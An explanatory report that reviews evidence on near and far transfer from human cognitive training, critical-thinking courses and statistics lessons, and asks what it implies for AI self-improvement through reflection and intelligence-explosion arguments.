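# What the far-transfer failures of cognitive training imply for AI self-improvement through reflection

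## The question and the ideas it rests on

Cognitive training is the repeated practice of mental exercises, such as memory games, attention drills or lessons in critical thinking, in the hope of becoming better at thinking in general. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether it improves performance on anything besides the exercises themselves. A similar question arises in much newer research on artificial intelligence (AI), where developers now build systems that criticise their own answers, write down lessons from past attempts and sometimes rewrite the procedures by which they improve. In this report, reflection means a system's use of its own past output or reasoning to improve.

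It is tempting to carry the human results over to the machines. The inference runs like this:

1. In people, general mental training seldom improves performance much beyond the practised tasks.
2. Reflection in AI systems is a similar kind of training.
3. So AI systems that improve themselves through reflection will level off.

The premise about people has respectable support. Simons, Boot and colleagues (2016), in *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?*, reviewed the studies that brain-training companies cite and found little evidence of benefit on tasks distant from the trained ones. But brain games are only one kind of training, and schooling or lessons in self-monitoring might work differently. Even if the premise about people is true, the premise about machines could be false, because a program that receives a test result after every attempt may not be comparable to someone playing memory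 games on a phone. And if training in people turned out to transfer widely, a close similarity between people and machines would be a reason to expect more from AI self-improvement.

### Near and far transfer

Transfer of learning occurs when learning in one context changes performance in another. Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the practised one. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, give the example of a garage mechanic who repairs the engine of a new car model built much like earlier ones. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with the practised one. It would occur if years of tracing faults in engines also made the mechanic better at tracing an error in a set of accounts.

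Perkins and Salomon concede that the notions of near and far transfer "resist precise codification". Even ordinary learning involves a little transfer, since no exam repeats the exact conditions of practice. Simons and colleagues judge distance by how many elements two tasks share, and admit that without a good theory of similarity, researchers can make only relative judgements. They would count transfer from one laboratory speed task to another as fairly near, and transfer from the laboratory to decisions while driving as fairly far.

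Some cases are hard to classify as near or far transfer. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves rings of different sizes among three pegs. In another version, three monsters pass crystal globes to one another under rules that are logically the same. Perkins and Salomon leave open whether carrying a strategy from the rings to the monsters is near or far transfer, because the structure is nearly identical but everything else is different.

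### Measuring a gain

People tend to do better the second time they take a test, even without training. Experimenters can subtract this practice effect by using a passive control group, which takes both tests and does nothing special in between. But people who have spent ten hours on a training programme expect to improve, and may do better for that reason alone. Experimenters therefore use an active control group, which gets an equally engaging activity, so that expectation alone cannot explain a gain.

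Simons and colleagues warn that giving the control group something to do is not enough. If the training is a memory exercise that gets harder as the player improves, the control activity should get harder too and differ only in leaving out the memory component. Even then, participants know which activity they did, whereas patients in a drug trial cannot tell the drug from the sugar pill. Simons and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure what each group expected.

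Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, *g*, which is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. If a trained group finishes 3 points ahead of its control group on an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points, *g* is about 0.2. The correction is small, a reduction of roughly 4% with twenty participants in total.

A common scale lets reviewers average results from studies that used different tests, but the average may mean little for far transfer. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a taxonomy by the psychologists Barnett and Ceci, sets out nine dimensions along which transfer can vary, including subject matter, physical setting and purpose. Barnett and Ceci call a single effect size for far transfer misguided because it would combine studies that differ on several of these dimensions at once.

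### How a language model learns

A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots and coding agents, is a neural network, a huge set of numerical weights that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Later they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Refinement after pretraining is called post-training, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international expert assessment, describes it as an increasing focus of work on capabilities. Developers then wrap the model in a scaffold of code, prompts, tools and memory, which makes it an agent that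 can run programs, search files and work through a task in many steps.

The results of reflection can end up in different parts of this arrangement. A model that rereads and improves an answer may keep nothing afterwards. An agent that writes a note about a failed attempt stores the lesson as text for itself or a copy to read next time. If developers train the model on its corrected answers, the lesson goes into the weights. Some systems also split the work between a task agent, the program that does a task, and a meta agent, the program that rewrites agents to improve them.

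### Metacognition, self-correction and verifiers

Metacognition is monitoring and steering one's own thinking, including judging whether one is right. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, describes it as a loop. Monitoring produces a judgement, such as how likely an answer is to be correct, and control acts on it by changing strategy or making more effort. A student who notices that they have calculated a negative length and starts the problem again is doing both.

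Psychologists measure monitoring in more than one way. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the actual share of right answers. Someone who feels 90% sure of every right answer and 80% sure of every wrong one has perfect sensitivity and very poor calibration. They would know which answers to recheck first but would badly underestimate how many were wrong.

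Liu and colleagues observe that AI papers often apply "metacognition" to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output, which only loosely fits the psychological meaning. The shared name is therefore weak evidence that reflection in AI resembles the training psychologists have studied.

A narrower term is intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no information from outside itself. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard procedure in which a model answers a question, then revisits it and revises the answer, on some tasks after writing a critique. External feedback is information from tests, tools, people or the world about whether an answer is right. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a paper on small language models, counts tools, outside knowledge sources and evaluation metrics as external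 feedback. Stav and colleagues distinguish the two because a gain made with outside help does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

The distinction between intrinsic and external correction is not always clear in practice. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, lists the Reflexion method under both, and has a separate category for models specially trained to correct themselves.

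A verifier is anything that can tell right answers from wrong ones, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Verifiers are most valuable where checking is much easier than solving. Stav and colleagues use the satisfiability problem, or SAT, as their extreme case. The solver gets a logical formula and must choose true or false for each variable so that the whole formula is true. Fifty variables allow more than a thousand trillion combinations, yet anyone can check a proposed one by filling in the values. If a short program does the checking and reports the result to the model, the model has external feedback. If the model checks the formula itself, the correction is still intrinsic, even though the check is easy.

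### Good's argument and where transfer enters it

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

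Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds an unstated step, that the process can repeat, with each machine designing the next. The paper calls this loop recursive self-improvement, and applies the term even when people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. By this broad definition, the loop already exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the assessment that heise online summarised, describes AI tools as routine in AI development, where they write training code, help design hardware and generate synthetic training data.

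Good's definition describes a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity. Machine design is one of those activities, so his argument doesn't have to explain how skill at other tasks would transfer to it. Actual systems get better at particular tasks, such as fixing bugs or answering mathematics questions. For the intelligence explosion to start from there, skill at such a task must become skill at designing the next system. This would be what Simons and colleagues call vertical transfer, where simpler skills contribute to a more complex one, as recognising letters does to reading.

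In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made this step an explicit assumption, the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and also gives a version that doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. That version uses two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with more G. H is a capacity people care about for its own sake. For example, G might be programming and H some kind of reasoning. If good programmers build better programmers, G grows with each round, but H grows with it only to the extent that the two are correlated.

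In this version, transfer matters in two places. The first is inside the loop, where the practised skill must carry over into building a successor. If the system already practises building successors, near transfer is enough, and narrow learning by itself would not stop the loop. The second is the prediction that growth in G will also bring skill in medicine, diplomacy or military planning, which depends on far transfer. In principle, a system could keep getting better at AI research and stay mediocre at most other things.

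### Spread, rate and ceiling

The premise about people concerns how widely a gain spreads, while the conclusion about AI concerns how gains add up over time. Arguments about self-improvement often treat these as the same thing. For any gain, we can ask whether it spreads to other tasks, whether it speeds up later gains, and whether it raises the limit on what the system can eventually do.

A coding agent might learn, by reviewing its own failures, to write tests before it writes code. The habit spreads if the agent also starts checking its work in chemistry. It raises the rate of improvement if the tests help the agent find the next improvement to its own scaffold sooner. It raises the ceiling if the agent can now fix bugs that it would never have fixed before, however long it worked. These effects can occur in any combination. For example, the agent might reach the same final score in half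 as many rounds, which is a higher rate under an unchanged ceiling, without any benefit to its work in chemistry.

Gains compound when each improvement makes the next one larger or quicker to reach. The generation time is how long one full round of self-improvement takes, and Forethought treats it as a neglected influence on the speed of the whole process. Whether progress is accelerating also depends on how growth is measured. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes absolute growth, in which a step from 1 to 2 equals a step from 2 to 3, from relative growth, in which it equals a step from 2 to 4. A quantity that doubles every year accelerates in absolute terms but grows at a constant rate in relative terms.

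A plateau forms when successive gains shrink so that the total approaches a ceiling. Chalmers imagines a 10% increase in intelligence that yields a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation improves on the last, but the total never passes about 21% above the starting point. Diminishing returns can therefore create a ceiling even if intelligence has no natural limit. Chalmers treats a natural limit as a separate way for the argument to fail. He adds the possibility that more intelligent systems are not better designers, which would be a failure of spread.

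Forecasters use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at AI research to far beyond it. How long a takeoff lasts depends mostly on the rate of improvement, and whether one happens at all depends on the ceiling. Early growth gives little information about the ceiling, since, as Forethought notes, an exponential curve often turns out to be the lower part of an S-shaped one. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model extended the trend and projected an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

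## What brain training changes and what it leaves unchanged

The most studied kind of brain training targets working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, as when someone adds up a bill in their head. People who do well on tests of working memory also tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. Training should improve reasoning if it enlarges working memory itself, but not if it only makes people better at the exercises.

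### The n-back task and the 2008 result

In an n-back task, a person watches a stream of items and decides whether each one matches the item *n* places earlier. The Psychonomic Society's article *Working memory workout* gives the example stream 1, 4, 2, 4, 4. In a 2-back task, only the fourth item is a match, because the item two places before it is also a 4, while in a 3-back task only the fifth item is a match.

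The dual n-back task presents two streams at once. In the version that Redick, Shipstead and colleagues used for *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (2013), a square appears somewhere on the screen for half a second while a voice speaks a letter. The player then has 2.5 seconds to press one key if the position matches the one *n* trials earlier, and another if the letter does. The program keeps the task hard as the player improves by adjusting *n* after each block of 20 + *n* trials. It raises *n* by one if the player was more than 90% accurate on both streams, and lowers it by one if accuracy fell below 70%.

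*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues, 2008) reported that practice on this task raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence, and that more practice raised them further. A later paper, *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, reports that participants trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, then took a test that involved finding the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Training accounted for about 7% of the variation in their final scores.

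Redick and colleagues point out that the main result combined four small experiments, with 8, 12, 17 or 19 days of training and 7 to 11 people per group. The 8-day groups took a different intelligence test from the others. The 12-day and 17-day groups had 10 minutes for their test, while the 19-day groups had 20. The 8-day and 12-day trainees did not gain significantly more than their controls. People might need a lot of training to benefit, or the results might have differed between experiments for some other reason. The controls had no contact with the experimenters between tests, so the trainees' expectation of improving could explain some of the difference.

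### The failed replication

Redick and colleagues tried to repeat the result with better controls. They assigned 24 young adults to the dual n-back task, 29 to a visual search task and 20 to no training. The visual search group had to find an F among Es and Ts and report which way it faced, and the program added distracting letters as they improved. Earlier research had found no link between this skill and working memory, so this group did comparable work without training working memory. Both training groups completed 20 sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. The experimenters did not tell any participants that they were in a training study.

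Everyone took 17 tests before, halfway through and after the training. Eight of the tests measured fluid intelligence. Twenty-two of the 24 n-back trainees reached a higher level in their last session than in their first. Yet neither training group improved more than the untrained group on any of the 17 tests. The n-back trainees did not even improve on two other tests of working memory, which involved recalling sequences of letters or locations. Three of the reasoning tests were too easy to leave much room for improvement, but removing them did not change the result.

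Ten of the 23 n-back trainees nevertheless said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with five of 49 in the other groups. Some wrote that they could focus better in class or handle several tasks at once, though the tests of multitasking showed no such gain.

Other teams got similar results. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, young adults who did 20 sessions of dual n-back were still better at it six months later but had not improved on any untrained measure. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) compared five weeks of n-back with training in processing speed among 57 adults aged 30 to 60 and found no improvement in working memory, speed or fluid intelligence.

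### Why small trials mislead

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) found in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* that the typical group in this field has about 20 people. They calculate that a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. An effect of 0.9 would mean gaining 13 or 14 points on an intelligence test from a few weeks of practice.

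The arithmetic is simple. Even if training does nothing, two groups of *n* people will differ somewhat by chance, typically by about √(2/*n*) standard deviations. For groups of 20 this is 0.32. By the usual 5% standard, researchers call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 times that amount, or about 0.62. To have an 80% chance of passing this threshold, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the chance variation, which is roughly 0.9. Turned around, the formula gives the number of people needed per group:

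*n* ≈ 2 × (2.8 / effect)²

For an effect of 0.3, which Sala and colleagues consider more realistic, *n* is about 175. Almost no study in the field has been that large.

Suppose training has a true effect size of 0.3 and many teams test it with 20 people per group. Only about 15% of the teams would get a significant result, and they would all report an effect at least twice the true size. If journals favour significant results, readers would mostly see these inflated estimates. Sala and colleagues suspect that most of the significant findings about brain training are false positives, but they accept that low power doesn't by itself show that the true effect is zero.

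Small samples weaken negative results too. Redick and colleagues calculated that repeated testing gave them a better than 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. But with 20 to 29 people per group, they could easily have missed an effect size of 0.3 on any single test. Settling the question requires combining many studies.

### What the combined studies show

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Sala and colleagues ran a second-order meta-analysis, which combines meta-analyses and tests whether their results differ by more than chance. Their data covered 332 samples, 21,968 participants and 1,555 effect sizes.

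They also made two corrections. One was to keep only the trials with active control groups. The other was for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to stay unpublished. If small studies reach print mainly when they find large effects, reported effects will grow as precision falls. Sala and colleagues mostly estimated this trend and extended it to an imaginary study with no sampling error at all. Their average effects, in standard deviations, were:

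| Outcome | All trials | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training, other memory tasks (near transfer) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training, reasoning, language and other skills (far transfer) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, including chess, music and video games (far transfer) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

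Near transfer remains after both corrections. The corrected effect was largest in children without learning disabilities, at 0.49, compared with 0.14 in adults and 0.16 in older adults. Far transfer is small before the corrections and disappears after them, and its differences between programmes and age groups are no larger than chance would produce.

The exact zero warrants some caution because, when their test found no evidence of an effect, Sala and colleagues generally used whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero. This rule lowers the average and may make the programmes look more alike than they are. But most of the decline appears without it. Pooling all 134 samples with active controls directly, with no correction for publication bias, gave an effect of 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07). The top of that range equals about one point on an intelligence test.

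Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition", but these data can't support so broad a claim. Most programmes were short, and Sala and colleagues measured effects only at the end of training because few studies followed people for longer. They also cite evidence that years of schooling have a modest but fairly consistent effect on general cognitive ability.

### A larger capacity or a better technique

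The gains on memory tasks could mean that training enlarges working memory, or that people learn techniques for a certain type of test. Redick and colleagues estimate that working memory and fluid intelligence share about half of their variation, so working memory could improve without any effect on reasoning. But Sala and colleagues argue that a real increase in capacity should have improved at least some of the many skills that depend on it. They therefore favour the explanation that people learn techniques.

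*The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) combined 50 studies of Cogmed, a commercial programme in which people recall increasingly long sequences. Gains were largest on tests that resembled the exercises, smaller on other memory tests, and near zero for attention, intelligence, language and mathematics. Psychologists would expect this pattern if transfer depends on the elements that two tasks share. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues found that training on one family of memory tasks improved performance on similar tasks with different materials but did not improve fluid intelligence.

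Training on the n-back task transfers even more narrowly. A 2017 meta-analysis by Soveri and colleagues (summarised by the Psychonomic Society) found large gains on untrained versions of n-back, but gains on other working-memory tasks were small and no larger than those on fluid intelligence. People seem to learn how to do n-back tasks, which would also explain why Redick's trainees did no better at recalling letters and locations.

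### Chess, music and video games

Chess masters and expert musicians are more intelligent than average. Lessons may make children cleverer, as schools and parents hope, or intelligent people may be more likely to excel at chess and music. To separate these explanations, researchers have to assign children to lessons and compare them with children who do something else. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports small to moderate benefits from chess and music instruction, but the benefits were smaller in better-designed experiments.

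The later figures from Sala and colleagues show how much the control group matters. Music training had an average effect of 0.19 on distant skills across all trials, but 0.03 in trials with active controls. For video games other than action games, the effect in adults fell from 0.15 to 0.03. Action games had an effect of about 0.1 either way, but the results were lopsided in a way that suggests missing studies, and the corrected estimate is about zero. Only three chess samples had an active control group. Their average effect was 0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.25, so the chess result is much less certain than the one for working-memory training.

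### The defenders and the reply

Many researchers in the field reject such a sweeping verdict. In 2019, a group of 48 cognitive-training researchers (Green and colleagues) recommended more funding and better methods. They argued that "brain training" is not a useful category, because each programme is different and should have its own pattern of effects. They also thought that studies used such different methods that comparing them was difficult or impossible. Pergher and colleagues list many differences between n-back training studies that could explain the conflicting results, including age, amount of practice, the version of the task and the type of control group.

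Gobet and Sala (2022), in "Cognitive Training: A Field in Search of a Phenomenon", reply that researchers should check whether studies really disagree before trying to explain why. They borrow an example from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, who used a computer to generate the results of 30 studies from a single true correlation of 0.33 between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. The resulting correlations run from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of the 30 are significant. The link seemed to appear more often in large organisations than in small ones, and it would be easy to invent a theory about why, but the apparent disagreements came entirely from small samples.

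Gobet and Sala find that far-transfer results vary little between studies beyond chance, and that the type of control group explains most of this variation. Au and colleagues dispute this. They reviewed earlier meta-analyses and found no meaningful difference between active and passive controls. Gobet and Sala answer that this review counted some studies more than once and mixed near and far transfer. They also complain that many reviewers accept almost any activity as an active control. For instance, a laboratory in Padua repeatedly found medium to large benefits in older adults, but its control participants often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. When another study compared the same training with a demanding search task, near transfer was small and far transfer was absent.

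Another defence is that training works for some people but averages hide their gains. In a 2011 study of children, Jaeggi and colleagues found no overall effect on fluid intelligence. When they split the trained children by how much they had improved at the memory game, the half that had improved more did show a gain. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance*, a later study of children, made the same split and found no significant transfer, although its training differed in length and appeal.

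Even where such a pattern appears, it is weak evidence. Children who improve most at a game may be more motivated, and motivation could also raise their scores on a second intelligence test. Gobet and Sala point out that gains on two tests can be correlated without training having caused either. They also argue that if the average effect is zero and some people benefit, others must be harmed, which is hard to believe of a memory game. This argument works only if the average is exactly zero. If one person in ten gained half a standard deviation and everyone else gained nothing, the average would be 0.05 standard deviations, which is inside the confidence interval for trials with active controls. A small group may therefore benefit, but nobody has shown how to identify them in advance.

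Newer work has not settled the argument in the defenders' favour. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025), a paper on healthy ageing, describes mixed evidence of transfer and limited benefits from computerised training. *From Sensation to Action* (2026), a review of cognitive and motor training, still treats transfer as the field's central question.

### Speed training and dementia

The most prominent evidence for a lasting benefit comes from ACTIVE, a trial that began in 1998 with 2,802 people aged 65 and over. Researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to a no-contact control group. Training took up to ten sessions over five or six weeks. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) describes the speed exercise as quickly finding visual information on a screen, in tasks that become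 more complex and allow less time. Some trainees also received booster sessions about one and three years later.

In *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed 2,021 of the participants through US Medicare insurance records. Within 20 years, 49% of the control group had received a dementia diagnosis, compared with 40% of people assigned to speed training with boosters. The hazard ratio was 0.75 (confidence interval 0.59 to 0.95), meaning that at any given time, people in the training group who were still undiagnosed were receiving diagnoses at a rate 25% lower than undiagnosed controls.

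*Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026), an announcement by the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the study, reports the 25% figure. It applies only to the people who had boosters. Those who completed speed training without them had a hazard ratio of 1.01, which means no benefit. The speed group as a whole had a ratio of 0.87, which was not significant. The memory and reasoning groups had almost the same ratios, 0.85 and 0.88, so the overall results give little reason to think that speed training works better than the other two.

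There are other reasons for caution. Coe and colleagues compared the controls with six groups, two for each type of training, one with boosters and one without. Only the speed group with boosters differed significantly after adjustment for age, health and other factors. People could receive boosters only if they had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions, but the controls did not have to meet any such requirement. A fairer test compares speed trainees who were assigned boosters with those who met the same requirement but were not, and it gives a borderline ratio of 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.00. The booster analysis was also missing from the study's preregistration, the public plan that researchers file in advance. Coe and colleagues call this an oversight and note that boosters were part of the trial's design from the start. One of them, Karlene Ball, owns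 stock in the company that sells the speed training.

Gobet and Sala had concluded in 2022 that ACTIVE offered no compelling evidence of far transfer. The dementia result is a reason to run another trial, with booster sessions and an active control group, because delaying a diagnosis is very different from spotting objects on a screen. Earlier follow-ups also linked speed training to fewer at-fault car collisions after six years. But Coe and colleagues did not test whether trainees reasoned better, and a programme might delay dementia in old age without making a healthy adult better at solving new problems.

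## What courses in critical thinking and self-monitoring achieve

Courses in critical thinking teach students to look for hidden assumptions, ask what evidence would count against a claim, and check their reasoning before committing to an answer. Brain games such as dual n-back exercise a capacity without giving any advice about how to think. AI reflection is much closer to the courses. An agent that reviews a failed attempt and writes "run the tests before reporting success" has gained a strategy, but its network is no larger. The failure of working-memory training to improve reasoning is therefore weak evidence about reflection, and courses that teach strategies and self-checking are a fairer test.

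The courses vary widely in how specific their advice is. Some teach one rule, such as not trusting small samples, while others encourage students to think carefully about everything. Researchers often call both critical thinking, although the two kinds of course have quite different results.

### Lessons in critical thinking

The largest synthesis of this research is a 2015 meta-analysis by the education researcher Philip Abrami and colleagues. Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), an appraisal for teachers from the Technical University of Munich, reports that across the meta-analysis's 341 comparisons, lessons in critical thinking raised scores on general tests of critical thinking by *g* = 0.30. With that effect, the average student who took the lessons would score above about 62% of students who did not. The benefit was similar for children and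 adults, for science and other subjects, and for courses lasting an hour or a whole semester.

An effect of 0.30 is much larger than the far transfer found in the best trials of brain training, but the critical-thinking tests were also closer to what the courses taught. In a typical test, students read a short passage and judge whether a conclusion follows from it, or identify what the writer has assumed. The courses give them practice at exactly these kinds of question, usually with different passages, which may be on other topics.

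When the test used the subject matter of the course, the average effect was larger, at 0.57. This suggests that students lose about half of the gain when the topic changes. However, the two averages come from different sets of studies, which may also have differed in other ways. Giving the same students both kinds of test is more informative, but only two of the 45 studies that Schoute and Alexander reviewed in *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education* did so. In one, a redesigned physics course improved critical thinking about electricity and magnetism, compared with the ordinary course, but did not improve scores on a general test. The other, in political science, also found a larger gain on the subject-specific test.

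Across all 45 studies, however, general measures improved almost as often as subject-specific ones (64% versus 67%) when students' thinking was tested directly. These percentages count small and large gains equally, so they don't show how much of a gain carries over. Schoute and Alexander also found that interventions succeeded more often when students rated their own thinking (80%) than when they had to demonstrate it (65%). Students may be poor judges of whether a course has worked, like the people in the n-back trial who felt sharper without scoring higher.

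The quality of the evidence is uneven. An earlier meta-analysis by Abrami's team, published in 2008, covered 117 studies and 20,698 participants. Its average effect was 0.34, but individual effects ranged from −1.0 to +2.75. Only 27 of the 161 effects came from randomized experiments, and 60 came from studies with the weakest designs, such as testing a single group before and after a course. The average was about the same for every type of design, which is somewhat reassuring, but the effects varied so widely that 0.34 is a poor predictor of what any particular course will do.

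The 2008 analysis also compared ways of teaching. Courses that taught the principles separately and then applied them to a subject had an average effect of 0.94. The average was 0.54 when teachers built explicit principles into subject lessons, 0.38 when they taught the principles without any particular subject, and 0.09 when students studied thought-provoking material without being told the principles. The 2015 analysis, which had more data and kept only the better studies, gave weaker support for making the principles explicit. It found no substantial differences between these approaches, although teaching the principles separately and applying them to concrete topics still did best.

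In *Instructional effects on critical thinking* (2008), 72 undergraduates worked in pairs on a problem with no single right answer. Pairs taught critical thinking through subject matter, with or without explicit principles, outperformed a control group. Pairs taught only general principles did not clearly outperform any other group, but with nine pairs in each group, the experiment could have missed a considerable benefit.

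In one of the more successful courses, students learned to ask better questions and could do so on new topics, but the test measured only the skill they had practised. In a study described by Clearinghouse Unterricht, Kaberman and Dori (2009) worked with more than 900 chemistry students in their last year of school. Some of them learned a scheme for classifying questions and practised writing complex ones. In the final test, students had to ask critical questions about unfamiliar topics, such as a chocolate diet or a toxin in apple juice, and the trained students did far better.

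### How much college adds

Several years of education might improve critical thinking more than a short course does. In *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), the psychologists Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel combined 71 research reports on students at four-year colleges. The American Educational Research Association's summary, *Study Snapshot* (2015), gives the overall gain as a move from the 50th to the 72nd percentile over four years. That is a little under 0.6 standard deviations, about twice the effect of a typical critical-thinking course.

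The share of this gain that college causes is harder to measure, because people mature between 18 and 22 wherever they are and most studies have no comparison group outside college. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015), a blog review of the literature, describes a one-year study that compared 30 students with 17 similar people who were not at college. Both groups improved, but the students gained 0.44 standard deviations more. With groups that small, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.3. Another study, which had no comparison group, found a gain of just 0.18 over the first two years. The review found no study that retested people after they left college.

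Comparisons of entering and leaving students give equally mixed results. *Measuring Critical-thinking Skills of Postsecondary Students* (2020), by the Ontario government agency HEQCO, found no significant difference between new and graduating students at the province's colleges. In an OECD study discussed in Conversable Economist's *Higher education and critical thinking* (2022), 58% of entering students and 47% of leaving students scored in the two lowest levels of a test of critical thinking and writing. Part of this improvement may be due to dropout, because weaker students are more likely to leave before the final test.

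Huber and Kuncel's result on explicit teaching is the most relevant to reflection. Colleges that added general critical-thinking instruction across the curriculum did not produce larger long-term gains. Nursing programmes make critical thinking a required skill, yet nursing students improved no more than others. These results can be consistent with Abrami's positive average, because Abrami and colleagues mostly compared students shortly after a course with students who had not taken it, while Huber and Kuncel measured whether such teaching leaves people better off years later than an ordinary education would. A short-term gain could fade, or other students could catch up through their normal coursework.

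Quintana and Schunn (2019) cite a national survey in which critical thinking was one of the two most common topics of first-year seminars in the United States, but they say there is little evidence that such seminars work.

### Learning one statistical rule

Much better evidence of wide transfer comes from teaching a single idea. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking About Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, which says that large samples reflect the population they come from more reliably than small ones and has many uses outside statistics. In one of their problems, a traveller who has a superb meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed on going back. One meal is a small sample, and a restaurant that serves one outstanding meal is probably not that good on average, but many people look for a cause such as a change of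 chef.

Their first experiment tested 347 adults and high-school students. Some read an explanation of the rule with a demonstration, some studied worked examples, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then answered open-ended questions about everyday situations. Either kind of training alone made people more likely to use statistical reasoning, and the two together helped most. In the review *Transfer Learning in Humans*, the pseudonymous writer niplav (2024) puts the effect at one logit, or about 0.55 standard deviations. One logit multiplies the odds of a statistical answer by 2.7, which would raise the share of such answers from 40% to about 64%.

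The second experiment tested whether the gain depended on the topic. Participants studied examples of only one kind of problem, such as random devices, measurable performances like sports scores, or subjective judgements of people and places. They improved about as much on the kinds they had not studied as on the kind they had. This is far transfer in subject matter, especially after a session of less than an hour. In other respects the transfer was near, since people took the test straight after training, in the same setting, and could easily guess that the lesson was supposed to help.

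Two further results bear on those doubts. Fong and colleagues telephoned students on an introductory statistics course at the start or end of term, presenting the call as a survey of opinions about sports. Those called at the end of term used more statistical reasoning on some of the questions, though nothing reminded them of the course. But in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning* (1991), Fong and Nisbett trained people with examples from either sport or ability testing and tested some of them two weeks later. The training transferred widely at first. After the delay, performance held up in the trained subject and declined in the other, although it remained better than that of untrained people.

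A related study of graduate students suggests that people improve at the kinds of reasoning their field uses. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested students on everyday problems. Two years of psychology or medicine improved statistical reasoning, while law and chemistry did not. Law students did improve at problems involving conditional rules, such as what a permission or obligation requires, which are a large part of legal work. All the students were in advanced education, so a general benefit from studying hard would not explain the pattern.

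### Forecasting and avoiding bias

The Good Judgment Project was a research team that entered forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. It recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probability of events around the world, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. The team randomly assigned some of them to a training module that took less than an hour. The module advised them to start from how often similar events have happened before, update their estimates as news arrives, consider simple statistical models, and review their past forecasts.

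*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared trained and untrained forecasters over four years. It used Brier scores, which square the gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. On a simple version of the scale, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Training improved scores by 6% to 11%, which would lower an average score of 0.20 to between about 0.18 and 0.19.

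This improvement is small, but the test was demanding. Forecasts were scored against real events, in many cases months after the training, and the questions covered many countries and topics. By the usual standards this is near transfer across a very wide field, because the module taught the same task that was tested, putting probabilities on world events. The control group had no alternative training, so motivation may account for some of the difference, though expecting to forecast well doesn't give anyone information about an election.

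Forecasting skill may not extend to other kinds of judgement. Tetlock, who co-led the project, and the journalist Dan Gardner warn in *Superforecasting*, quoted by niplav, that "judgment calibrated in one context transfers poorly, if at all, to another". Their example is bridge players, who can be well calibrated about tricks without becoming better political forecasters. niplav searched for research on whether forecasting skill transfers between subjects and found none.

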